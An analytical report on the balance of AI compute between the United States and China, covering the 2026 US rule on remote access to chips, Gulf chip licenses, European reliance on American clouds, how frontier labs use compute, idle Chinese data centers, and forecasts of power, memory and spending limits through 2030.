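For years the US government did not treat renting out a computer as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not ship a Blackwell chip to Beijing could therefore put it in Malaysia and let someone in Beijing use it.

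BIS (2026) says a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

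- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, which is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s.
- The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work as one system.
- What matters is where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A subsidiary in Singapore doesn't help.
- Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions".
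- Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters.

BIS has moved from classifying compute by where it is located to classifying it by who uses it. It now treats ByteDance's chips in Norway much as it would treat chips in China. The Norway deal alone is about six times over the limit.

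The limit is low enough to rule out serious training. In principle, Chinese companies could spread their rentals over many data centers and stay under the limit in each one, but keeping a million H100e that way would take more than 1,300 data centers. The restriction applies only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer, however, and Nscale's filings show how easily a parent company can be left out of the paperwork. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show people. And Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

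ChinaTalk's count from April 2026 and King's from May predate the rule, so both describe a market in which these rentals were legal. Pilz and Khan's projections came out after the rule, but Chinese companies could still have most of their rented compute at the end of December, the date the projections are for, because the 90-day period runs until February 17, 2027. If they lost all of it afterward, the American lead measured by use would return to roughly the 11 to 1 that Pilz and Khan found when measuring by location. It could go higher if American companies took over the vacated chips.

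Some of the effect may come early. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that banks have frozen loans for related projects and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as facing a crisis, partly because American labs are also restricting distillation.

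It is too early to know how strict enforcement will be. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about earlier deals are open to challenge, and BIS is taking comments until January 19. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers both a bargain with China and robust enforcement, and expects an outcome between the two.

### The Gulf: plenty of power, but chips need permission

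The Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can get things built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the Emirates first in a model that assumes an unlimited supply of chips, but the US government decides how many chips a developer in the Gulf can buy.

In January 2025 the US issued a rule, which never fully took effect, capping chip imports for a middle tier of countries. This tier included most of the world, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if it adopted American-style chip controls. Fifty thousand H100s need only about 65 megawatts of IT power, so a country with gigawatts to spare could have filled its quota with one medium-sized data center.

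Cloud companies that the US government had vetted could build in these countries outside the cap. So a Gulf state could host far more compute than it could own, and a ranking by location would have credited it with chips that American companies controlled.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it. But the new rule restores license requirements for a group of countries including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company's limit is about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger.

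For a Gulf state, the binding constraint is often a license for chips. A license for another 35,000 chips would add a great deal of compute, while another power plant would add little until the state gets that license.

Once the chips are installed, the US and host governments each have leverage over the other. The US can refuse the next shipment, but the host government has authority over the site and its electricity. Chips in Abu Dhabi that serve an American laboratory count as American by use, yet they are exposed to regional war and subject to another government's laws. Analysts who count them in full toward the American total are assuming that relations stay good.

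### Europe: chips nearby that belong to someone else

European companies can usually get compute, but they rent much of it from American companies. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market, while European providers had about 15 percent. Those figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. The big American companies probably have an even stronger position in AI, since they have bought so many of the world's leading chips.

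If a German carmaker runs an AI model in an Amazon data center in Frankfurt, the compute is German by location and use but American by ownership. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American courts demand data that Amazon stores there, and American sanctions could force Amazon to drop a customer. Having the data center in Germany gives the carmaker a faster connection and the protection of German law on site, but the carmaker still depends on an American company.

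Ownership may not matter much for ordinary commercial purposes. The carmaker gets the same chips as an American competitor, at similar prices, and a ranking by ownership would badly understate how much AI Germany can use. But someone asking whether Germany could keep its AI systems running during a serious dispute with Washington would need the ownership figure. The question is reasonable, since under the 2025 cap Switzerland was to face the same limit as Saudi Arabia.

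European totals by location can mislead in the opposite direction too. ByteDance's chips raise Norway's total and do nothing for Norwegian AI.

### When is renting as good as owning?

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Both have trained some of the best models in the world on rented compute. An analyst who counted only the chips developers own would conclude that both companies had almost no compute.

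Renting works for them because their contracts are large, the chips are in clusters built for training, and their own government has little reason to cut them off. Chinese companies could meet the first two conditions. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models there.

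ChinaTalk doubted that rented compute was useful for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter much. That is probably right, because the heavy traffic in training is between chips in the same cluster, and the engineers in Beijing only send instructions and get results back. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle, and these restrictions would also make it harder to serve Chinese users from Malaysia.

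Chinese companies lack security against being cut off from rented compute. Suppose a company rents chips for five years, with a fixed chance at the start of each year of losing access for good. It can expect about 4.3 years of use if that chance is 5 percent, but only about 2.7 if it is 20 percent. Two countries that rent equal amounts of compute today could therefore have very different amounts to count on.

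The risk of losing access to chips matters less for training than for serving users. A training run may take a couple of months, and the developer keeps the finished model even if the chips are gone the next day. A service that answers questions for millions of people needs its chips every day. Research falls in between, because a laboratory that loses its chips keeps what it learned from past experiments but can't run new ones.

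Owning chips also carries risks. A smuggled cluster is safe from a change in American cloud rules, but its owner paid extra for the chips and can't get Nvidia to repair them. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can do so. In 2025, a Chinese developer could reasonably have preferred a legal lease in Johor to a smuggled cluster. Since November 2026 the lease has looked much less safe, so smuggled and Chinese-made chips have become more valuable to that developer, even though the chips have not improved.

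## How compute is divided within a country

Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents (H100e) of chips. In Country A, one developer controls 400,000 of them. In Country B, 100 companies and local governments have 10,000 each. If the chips run at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, the developer in Country A can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five days. (According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that.) Any one owner in Country B would need more than six months. But the two countries could serve about the same number of users, because each copy of a model runs on a fairly small group of chips.

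Countries also divide their compute among uses. A chip can't run an experiment and process a customer's question at the same time. Many AI chips do neither, and some of these run older kinds of AI, such as the recommendation systems that choose which posts, videos and ads people see.

### How much do the leading developers use?

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They rent much of it to other companies, though, so these figures don't show who uses it.

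Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that.
2. The power needs and speeds of Nvidia's servers, with some assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, convert this capacity to about 1.7 million H100e.
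3. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running. If it takes six, about 12 million were.
4. Dividing 1.7 million by these two totals gives 11 and 14 percent.

OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar estimate. But if the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, OpenAI's compute would be up to 30 percent lower. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add 25 percent.

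The evidence for the other leading developers is weaker:

| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An internal OpenAI memo and a large Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Its data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statements about its cloud business |
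| Meta's AI laboratory | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, and the Google and Meta figures are little more than educated guesses.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than twice as much as OpenAI used, but it isn't clear that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems and other internal uses take part of the rest. Meta's recommendation systems used about half of its chips in mid-2025, though the company has since moved toward advanced AI.

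The shares were also changing quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If a group of developers started with 20 percent of the total and grew as fast as OpenAI, and the world's total kept tripling each year, the group would have about 40 percent after two and a half years.

Dividing a single developer's compute by use is harder still. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, but outsiders can't check such figures at most companies. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish audited totals. The accounting is difficult because a conversation with a customer, which they count as serving, also contributes to research if the company later trains a model on it. Some chips are also idle at any given time because they are spares, have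 broken down or are in new racks that haven't started work.

### Idle data centers in China

China's compute is spread among technology companies, state-owned telecom operators and local governments. By July 2025, thousands of data centers backed by local governments had produced a glut, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Many operators had expected state companies and government agencies to become customers, but too few did.

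AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. This evidence is third-hand, since AIwire took the figure from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which took it from Chinese news outlets. The figure also describes new facilities in early 2025, and many of them may have found customers since.

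Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, a summary of Reuters' reporting from July 2025, said many Chinese data centers were idle or running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Developers had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. In May 2026, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gave the same range for some data centers in western China. Both figures may come from the same source, so they are weak evidence that utilization stayed the same over those ten months.

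The official figure is much higher. Xinhua, citing the industry ministry, reported that China's computing facilities had an overall utilization rate of 71.4 percent in mid-2026. Xinhua didn't define the rate, but it probably measures how much capacity is in use rather than how close chips come to their peak speed in real work. The figure covers all computing facilities, not only those for AI.

The official average and the reports of empty buildings can both be right. If a fifth of China's capacity ran at 25 percent and the rest at 83 percent, the average would be 71.4 percent. If the same average applied to AI data centers, their unused capacity would equal about 630,000 H100s. This estimate is based on China's official total and assumes that the total is measured at 16-bit speeds. Some unused capacity is normal, since no operator keeps every machine busy.

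Chinese AI companies are short of compute despite the empty data centers. Brookings attributes the shortage, which is worst for startups, to chip controls and limited capital. The empty sites most likely don't relieve it because much of the idle capacity has the wrong chips, is too small or is in the wrong place. If so, DeepSeek would gain little from an empty data center in western China but a great deal from another large Nvidia cluster.

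### The plan to link China's data centers

The Chinese government is trying to connect these sites into a national network. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes a layout with eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for planning computing and electricity together. By June 2026 China had built more than 70 data links between hubs and important regions. A national platform is connecting the computing services of 31 provinces and other regions, and its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and 2,000 computing products.

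Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) says the platform can now monitor and coordinate computing power nationwide. It also describes one of the smaller sites, an AI computing center in the mountains of Hubei province. Cheap hydropower and cool weather keep the center's running costs low, and it serves tourism, local government and a neighboring satellite company. That could be a good use of the chips, but it adds almost nothing to China's ability to train a leading model.

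A marketplace can match thousands of small jobs to suitable data centers, but it is much harder to get many chips to work together, as a large training run requires. China had 42 large AI clusters by the end of 2025, according to Global Times. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) describes them as "WanKa" clusters, meaning clusters of ten thousand cards. If each had only 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, the 42 together would provide about 320,000 H100e, or less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Some clusters are probably much larger, and many may use slower chips.

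### Serving users or training models

China's developers also have to decide how much of their compute to use for serving users, and price wars make that choice harder. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent. Low prices attract users, whose requests take up chips that could run experiments, and leave developers with less money to buy more chips.

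American companies face the same choice with much larger budgets. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Lennart Heim adds in a RAND commentary that American companies benefit from economies of scale. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a company with more compute to serve users can spread that cost over more of them.

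There is little public evidence of how Chinese companies divide their compute. DeepSeek uses Huawei chips for serving and seems to save its Nvidia chips for important training runs, which somewhat reduces competition between serving and training for the same chips.

### Could China pool its compute?

China might make up for having less compute by giving most of it to one project while American companies compete with one another. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, considers this objection to the argument that the US could safely slow its AI research. Parrack thinks it could because the US has about nine times China's compute, a ratio between IFP's projected leads of 8.1 to 1 by use and 11 to 1 by location.

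Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The two numbers imply a simple relationship:

Research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^a

Here a is ln(1.9) / ln(3.5), or about 0.51. This is close to a square root, so a laboratory needs about four times the compute to double its research speed. Research speed grows more slowly than compute because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and extra chips can't remove that wait.

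The 1.9 figure depends heavily on both assumptions. If the exponent were 0.3, a 3.5-fold lead in compute would make research only about 1.5 times as fast. IFP projects a 10-to-1 compute lead for America's top five developers over China's, and with that lead and an exponent of 0.51, American research would be more than three times as fast.

Parrack also considers what each country would have left for other purposes. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each uses half a unit for research. The US then has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

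| Scenario | US research | Chinese research | US remainder | Chinese remainder | Ratio of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US matches China | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 |
| The US spends twice as much as China | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 |
| Five American laboratories each match China | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 13 to 1 |
| China spends 90 percent on research and the US matches it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 81 to 1 |

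The arithmetic is sound, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest Parrack is wrong to say that each leading American laboratory could match half of China's compute with "a small fraction" of its own. If the US has 77 percent of the world's compute, as Heim's chart shows, and OpenAI uses 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute, then OpenAI has about 1.2 to 1.8 of America's 9 units. It would need roughly 30 to 40 percent of its compute to match half of China's, which is half a unit. xAI couldn't do so at all because it has less than half a unit.

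Pooling could therefore make a real difference. If OpenAI spent half of its compute on research, it would have 0.6 to 0.9 units, compared with 0.5 for a Chinese project using half of the country's compute. With Parrack's exponent, OpenAI's research would be only about 10 to 30 percent faster. If the Chinese project used all of the country's compute, its research would be somewhat faster than OpenAI's. These estimates combine OpenAI's share from the end of 2025 with a national ratio from October 2026. OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the world's, so its actual position is probably better than estimated here.

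### Obstacles to pooling

A national project would have trouble using all of China's compute. By ChinaTalk's count, more than a third of it was in rented data centers abroad, where the Chinese government can't simply reassign the chips. The rest is split among brands of chip that can't easily work together on one training run. Even if China gathered all the foreign chips it owned, legal and smuggled, they would make up only about a third of the total and would include many different models.

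Distance between data centers can also slow a training run, because its chips exchange updates constantly. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber, far longer than it takes to cross a data center. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim from Chinese media that a network linking data centers in 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and its article gives no test results from training a large model. The figure is plausible for jobs that exchange little data but would be remarkable for a large training run.

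These problems are less serious for research than for a final training run. A laboratory can run one experiment on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and another on Nvidia chips in Shanghai, then compare the results. Experiments and other development work may use several times as much compute as the final run. China could therefore get much of the benefit of pooling its chips without building a single cluster, as long as each experiment fits in one place and its software runs on the chips there.

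The political obstacles may be greater. Lin describes a market with 5,100 AI companies and more than 30 provincial governments, many of which support rival firms and want credit for the next DeepSeek. Companies also poach each other's researchers. Beijing can legally compel its companies to cooperate, but has so far struggled to coordinate them. A crisis, or clear evidence that one project was about to succeed, could change that.

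Pooling would also take compute from paying users. According to Li's figures, serving all of China's demand would require roughly as many chips as Huawei expects to make in 2026. If the government moved half of the country's compute to one project, Chinese companies would have to limit access, raise prices or use smaller models. That would conflict with Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy. Taking chips that are now idle would be less disruptive, but they are probably the least useful for advanced research.

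American companies can also pool compute without a government order, even while they compete. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A few more deals like that could offset much of what China gained from pooling.

However, China may not need to match the whole American industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs despite its much smaller total. The paper used a cluster of about 100,000 chips as its example of a leading American project. By November 2026, Colossus 2 alone had about half as much compute as ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese users at the end of 2025. CSIS expects a single training run to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling chips more necessary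 and more expensive.

### Choosing a measure for each purpose

| Purpose | Most useful measure | Approximate American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most advanced model | The largest group of compatible, well-connected chips that one developer can use | 18 to 1, comparing Colossus 2 with Huawei's Horinger site |
| Speeding up AI research | Research compute at each leading developer | 3.5 to 1 (Parrack) or 10 to 1 (Pilz and Khan) |
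| Serving users | Total compute left after research, recommendation systems and idle chips, preferably measured by memory bandwidth | 17 to 1, if each country spends half a unit on research |

The first ratio compares single sites, and Horinger may not be China's largest site. The research ratios use developers' total compute because the split between research and serving at Chinese companies is largely unknown. The serving ratio subtracts only research compute. It is also based on calculation speed, and a comparison by memory bandwidth would probably show a smaller lead.

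## How soon the constraints will shift

People who rank countries by chips and people who rank them by electricity are often talking about different years. In 2026 a country's working chips limit how much AI work it can do, and starting a new chip plant or transmission line won't help for years. By 2030 many of today's chips will be out of service, and plants started now could be running. A ranking for 2030 therefore has to give more weight to how fast a country can build and how much it can pay.

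In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, the world's AI data centers grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. On that forecast, more than nine-tenths of the compute in a 2031 ranking of countries doesn't exist yet.

Electricity could matter more by 2030, at least in the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much power each country could supply to AI data centers that year at $80 per megawatt-hour or less. China could supply 280 GW, more than twice as much as the United States. But Chinese hardware needs about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so 280 GW in China would do the work of about 110 GW of American equipment.

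An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast put the world total at 300 GW in 2030. If the United States had 70 percent of that, it would need 210 GW, at least one and a half times what Rhodium thinks it could supply. China, with 15 percent, would need 45 GW, about a sixth of its supply. The comparison is rough, and developers can afford to pay more than $80, but if both estimates are about right, power will limit the United States again by 2030 and still won't limit China.

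### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group modeled two directions for American policy. In the looser one, President Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the government enforces its controls on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

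| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production is weak | Lead in 2030 if it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 (the peak) | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The ratios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. This comparison favors China because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad but leaves out American data centers in other countries. Any chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States would count on both sides. The comparison probably helps explain why Rhodium starts from a lead of about 6 to 1, lower than the Institute for Progress's 8.1 to 1.

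With strict controls, China would have 6 percent as much compute as America in 2030 if its chip production is weak and 20 percent if it is strong. With looser controls, those figures would be 20 and 33 percent. Strong chip production and looser controls each add 13 or 14 percentage points, so they would increase China's compute by about the same amount if American compute is the same in all four cases. These percentages are converted from Rhodium's ratios, which are rounded to whole numbers, so the two effects may be less similar than they appear.

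Two of the endings have the same 5 to 1 ratio but would leave China in different positions. With looser controls and weak production, much of China's compute would come from American chips, and Washington could cut off access to the rented ones. With strict controls and strong production, China would make most of its own chips.

Losing rented compute has an immediate effect, which helps explain the sudden jump to 12 to 1 in 2027. By ChinaTalk's count, rentals made up 36 percent of the compute Chinese companies used at the end of 2025. Losing that share would raise a 6 to 1 American lead to about 9 to 1 before either country installed another chip. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that China's remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new remote-access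 rule came out less than a month later, and that forecast now looks much too high.

Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will probably keep American policy between the two scenarios. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance either way.

### Can China expand its chip production by 2030?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processor dies in 2027 for 1.2 million to more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. For the low figure, they assume that yields are poor and a quarter of China's advanced production goes to these chips. For the high figure, they assume that half of the dies work and the chips get half of that production.

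Memory would probably hold China back first. Morgan Stanley forecasts that China will produce enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. That is below even the low estimate for dies, though chips with ordinary memory would add to the total.

Recent trends don't favor Rhodium's strong case. In McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet the total computing power of its chips falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. For the strong case to come true, China would have to start gaining on Nvidia soon after 2027.

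Chipmaking tools could determine whether China's chip constraint eases. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for these tools, but Goujon and colleagues found that sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers had been growing 36 percent a year, while those of the five largest foreign suppliers shrank 3 percent a year. The Chinese companies are weakest in lithography, the step that prints circuits on silicon. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced tools that Chinese plants already have. Without spare parts and maintenance, those plants could produce less in 2028 than they do now.

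### Why forecasts of national shares disagree

Forecasts of each country's share of world compute look more settled than Rhodium's scenarios. The earlier draft of Europe 2031 reported an AI Futures Project forecast that the American share would fall from 87 percent in 2026 to 84 percent by the end of the decade, while China's would rise from 11 to about 16 percent. Europe 2031 accepted the trend for China but not the American figures.

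| Forecast | Year | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, older | Through 2027 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, newer | 2026 | 87% | 11% | 8 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, newer | About 2030 | 84% | 16% | 5 to 1 |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | Just under 70% | 15% | Under 5 to 1 |

The two forecasts for around 2030 differ mainly in the share of compute they give the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project gives other countries almost none, in effect assuming that all Western compute will be in the United States. Europe 2031 added up announced projects and gave Europe about 5 percent and the remaining countries about 11 percent. It assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which is optimistic for the largest projects. The consulting firm Deloitte expects companies from outside the United States and China to manage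 about 20 percent of the world's compute by 2030, up from 10 percent. All three could be partly right if some count compute by location and others by ownership.

The two forecasts agree on China, but they are not independent, because Europe 2031 took its figure for 2031 from the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project and Europe 2031 also both measure compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e, which implies that a gigawatt in China supplies about 40 percent as much computing power as one elsewhere. If the same ratio holds in 2030, the AI Futures Project's 84 to 16 split becomes an American lead of about 13 to 1 in computing power, and Europe 2031's becomes about 11 or 12 to 1. Both leads are within Rhodium's range for strict controls and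 far above its range for looser ones.

Policy can quickly change the ratio of American to Chinese compute because so much compute is new each year. In one IFP estimate, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would gain less than 4 times as much. If all American chip companies could sell China comparable chips, China might gain slightly more than the United States.

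If compute growth slows from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, as Europe 2031 forecasts, a change in export controls would move the ratio of American to Chinese compute much more in 2027 than in 2031. Suppose the United States starts a year with 9 units of compute and China with 1, and American compute triples. Under export controls that lead the United States to add 31 times as much compute as China, its lead grows to 17 to 1. Under controls that lead it to add four times as much, its lead shrinks to about 5 to 1. If American compute grows by only 25 percent, the same two policies lead to ratios of about 10 to 1 and 7 to 1.

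### Memory shortages in both countries

Nvidia is short of memory too. In July 2026 the chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company again said the shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The shortage also affects ordinary memory, and Hively (2026, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*) blames it for soaring graphics card prices.

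SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage, and its chief executive made the July prediction on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq. Its long-term contracts with customers are better evidence. They cover more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

Others worry about a glut instead. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports this concern among investors, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns of overcapacity. Memory makers are all expanding at once, and a drop in data center spending would leave them with too much capacity. The contracts make a glut in 2027 unlikely but provide much less evidence about 2029.

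A glut would help the United States more directly than China, because American rules ban HBM sales to Chinese companies. The current shortage even helps China in one way, because high prices have given CXMT, China's largest memory maker, more revenue to spend on expansion. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in computers and in HBM, has risen from 10 to more than 16 percent since 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues. A glut would reduce that revenue just as CXMT was trying to increase its HBM production.

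### Local opposition and the American grid

By early November 2026, a lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local bans or pauses on new data centers in force across 45 states, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 went in favor of tighter controls, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Many winning candidates had also promised to clamp down on the industry (*Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, ABC News, 2026).

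Three hundred local governments is a small fraction of the country's tens of thousands, and developers can often move to a county with fewer restrictions. Statewide bans would be much harder to avoid. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York in restricting data centers, though the midterms may have changed some minds.

The local movement may also have peaked. The lab counted 73 new moratoriums in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. But the most common length for a moratorium is one year, so local governments will have to decide in the summer of 2027 whether to renew many of them. Edmond, Oklahoma, has already extended its pause until the end of June. Memphis, where xAI built its data centers, has a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules.

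A law that Trump signed on December 3 speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centers seldom need federal permits, so the law should help power plants more than data centers.

Power shortages will take longer to fix. Goujon and colleagues expect equipment shortages, connection queues and permits to restrict new supply through 2030. After that, they see a chance of rapid improvement as advanced nuclear, geothermal and storage projects mature. An engineering professor told Yew and Wen that the United States also doesn't make enough transformers and buys some from China. A trade dispute could therefore lengthen the wait for power.

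If American sites fall behind, companies can install their chips in Canada, Europe or the Gulf. The share of compute located in the United States would fall, but American companies could still use the compute abroad. Local opposition is therefore more likely to make forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, which put nearly all Western compute in the United States, wrong than forecasts of what American companies can use.

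### How long can the spending continue?

American companies spent about five times as much as Chinese ones on data center infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. The AI Futures Project estimated that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, a tenfold lead in spending would buy about 16 times as much compute. The project put the American lead in spending on AI chips at only about fourfold, which would buy about six times as much compute.

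Because the American lead depends on such heavy spending, a financial slump would probably hurt the United States more than China. If American companies halved their spending and Chinese companies didn't, the 16-to-1 ratio in newly bought compute would fall to 8 to 1.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. This makes it harder to raise money for new data centers, especially for companies that rely on borrowing, but it won't stop most of those already under construction. SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast in November, giving tighter financing as one reason. Deloitte had judged chip orders for 2026 solid but warned that 2027 and 2028 could be very different if data centers don't earn enough.

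Spending can't keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise their share of the world's compute quickly for a few years, but that scaling beyond that would require an economic transformation. If AI brings about that transformation, the revenue it generates will help pay for further growth. Otherwise, money could replace chips as the binding constraint, and chips would become easier to get because fewer companies could afford them.

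### What a dated comparison needs

Comparing countries in a particular year requires estimating how fast each shortage is easing and what will become scarce next. In China, the first shortage is memory. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM between Huawei and Nvidia to shrink by 2028 while the gap in chip performance grows, so better chips would then matter more. None of these forecasts shows electricity becoming scarce in China by 2030.

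In the United States, chips and memory look scarcest through 2027, followed by power and building permits toward 2030. After that, the world may run short of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Europe 2031* projects about 700 of them by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, not much more than the forecast requires.

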